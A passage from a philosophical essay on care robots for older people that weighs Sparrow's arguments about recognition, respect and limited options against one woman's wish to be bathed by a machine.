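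A more cautious measure could assume that everyone with power over Ana uses it against her, which would give her 1 bit. But hardly anyone would have any empowerment under that measure, since a neighbour could always burn their house down. To avoid this, the calculation would have to leave out interference that a law, a contract or a switch reliably prevents. Deciding what they reliably prevent requires a judgement about institutions, which nobody can make by counting reachable states.

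### Recognition, and the wish to be alone

Even if Ana's contract, the law and an offline mode left no one with unchecked power over her robot, Sparrow would still see a possible loss. In *Robots in aged care*, he imagines a windowless nursing home between two factories. The beds turn the residents, a machine like a cross between an octopus and a car wash bathes them, and robot companions chat with them all day. The residents laugh and seem happy, but no outsider has entered the building for five years.

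Sparrow considers this a dystopia because he thinks how well a life goes depends on more than happiness. People can be happy in poor circumstances because they adapt and learn to want less. He names two goods that the residents lack whether or not they notice. *Recognition*, which an insult denies, consists of social relations that acknowledge someone as a particular person and a valued member of a community. *Respect* consists of relations in which that person's aims count as much as anyone else's, and an assault denies it. He argues that robots can provide neither good because they have no inner life and don't share human vulnerability.

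*In the hands of machines?* (Sparrow and Sparrow, 2006) gives a more everyday example. When a cleaner moves an armchair because an older woman asks, another person has taken her wishes seriously. If a robot moves it, the chair ends up in the same place, but she may not feel that she has exercised her autonomy.

Someone could reply that this is why Ana wants a robot for some tasks. She may hate having even a respectful stranger wash her, and with a machine she doesn't have to make conversation or wonder what it thinks of her body. Sparrow concedes that people may well prefer robots for bathing and dressing, or when a robot would let them stay in their own homes.

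He answers, first, that a free choice can still leave someone worse off, because the person loses recognition. Second, people choose from the options they have, and if a country spends its money on robots rather than on carers' wages, the only alternative to a robot may be no help at all. Third, engineers, officials and companies shape those options, and isolated older people have little say.

The first answer seems weak in Ana's case. Recognition doesn't have to come from everyone who touches her. If the robot washes her in private, she can spend the evening with friends who know her. Sparrow himself points out that the people who honour her choice also show her respect. His answer is much more convincing for someone who sees nobody except the carer. Sparrow and Sparrow cite Australian figures from 1999 showing that older people who lived alone spent over 79% of their waking time by themselves.

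The point about limited options is stronger. Someone who prefers a robot to a rushed and irritable carer might not prefer it to a carer with enough time. Sparrow and Sparrow therefore propose a deliberative poll, in which a representative group of older people would question robot makers and their critics, then compare robots with realistic alternatives, such as shorter visits from a person. They expected such a group to reject most of the proposed uses of robots in aged care, though they acknowledged the early evidence was mixed. Older people in one trial had been enthusiastic about a nursing home robot, while a survey had found little interest in robot carers.

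A poll like this would be a good way to decide what a government should pay for, but not who washes Ana. Even if most older people voted for human carers, that would be no reason to send one into her bathroom against her wishes. And if she tires of the machine, she will need a person who is still available to wash her.
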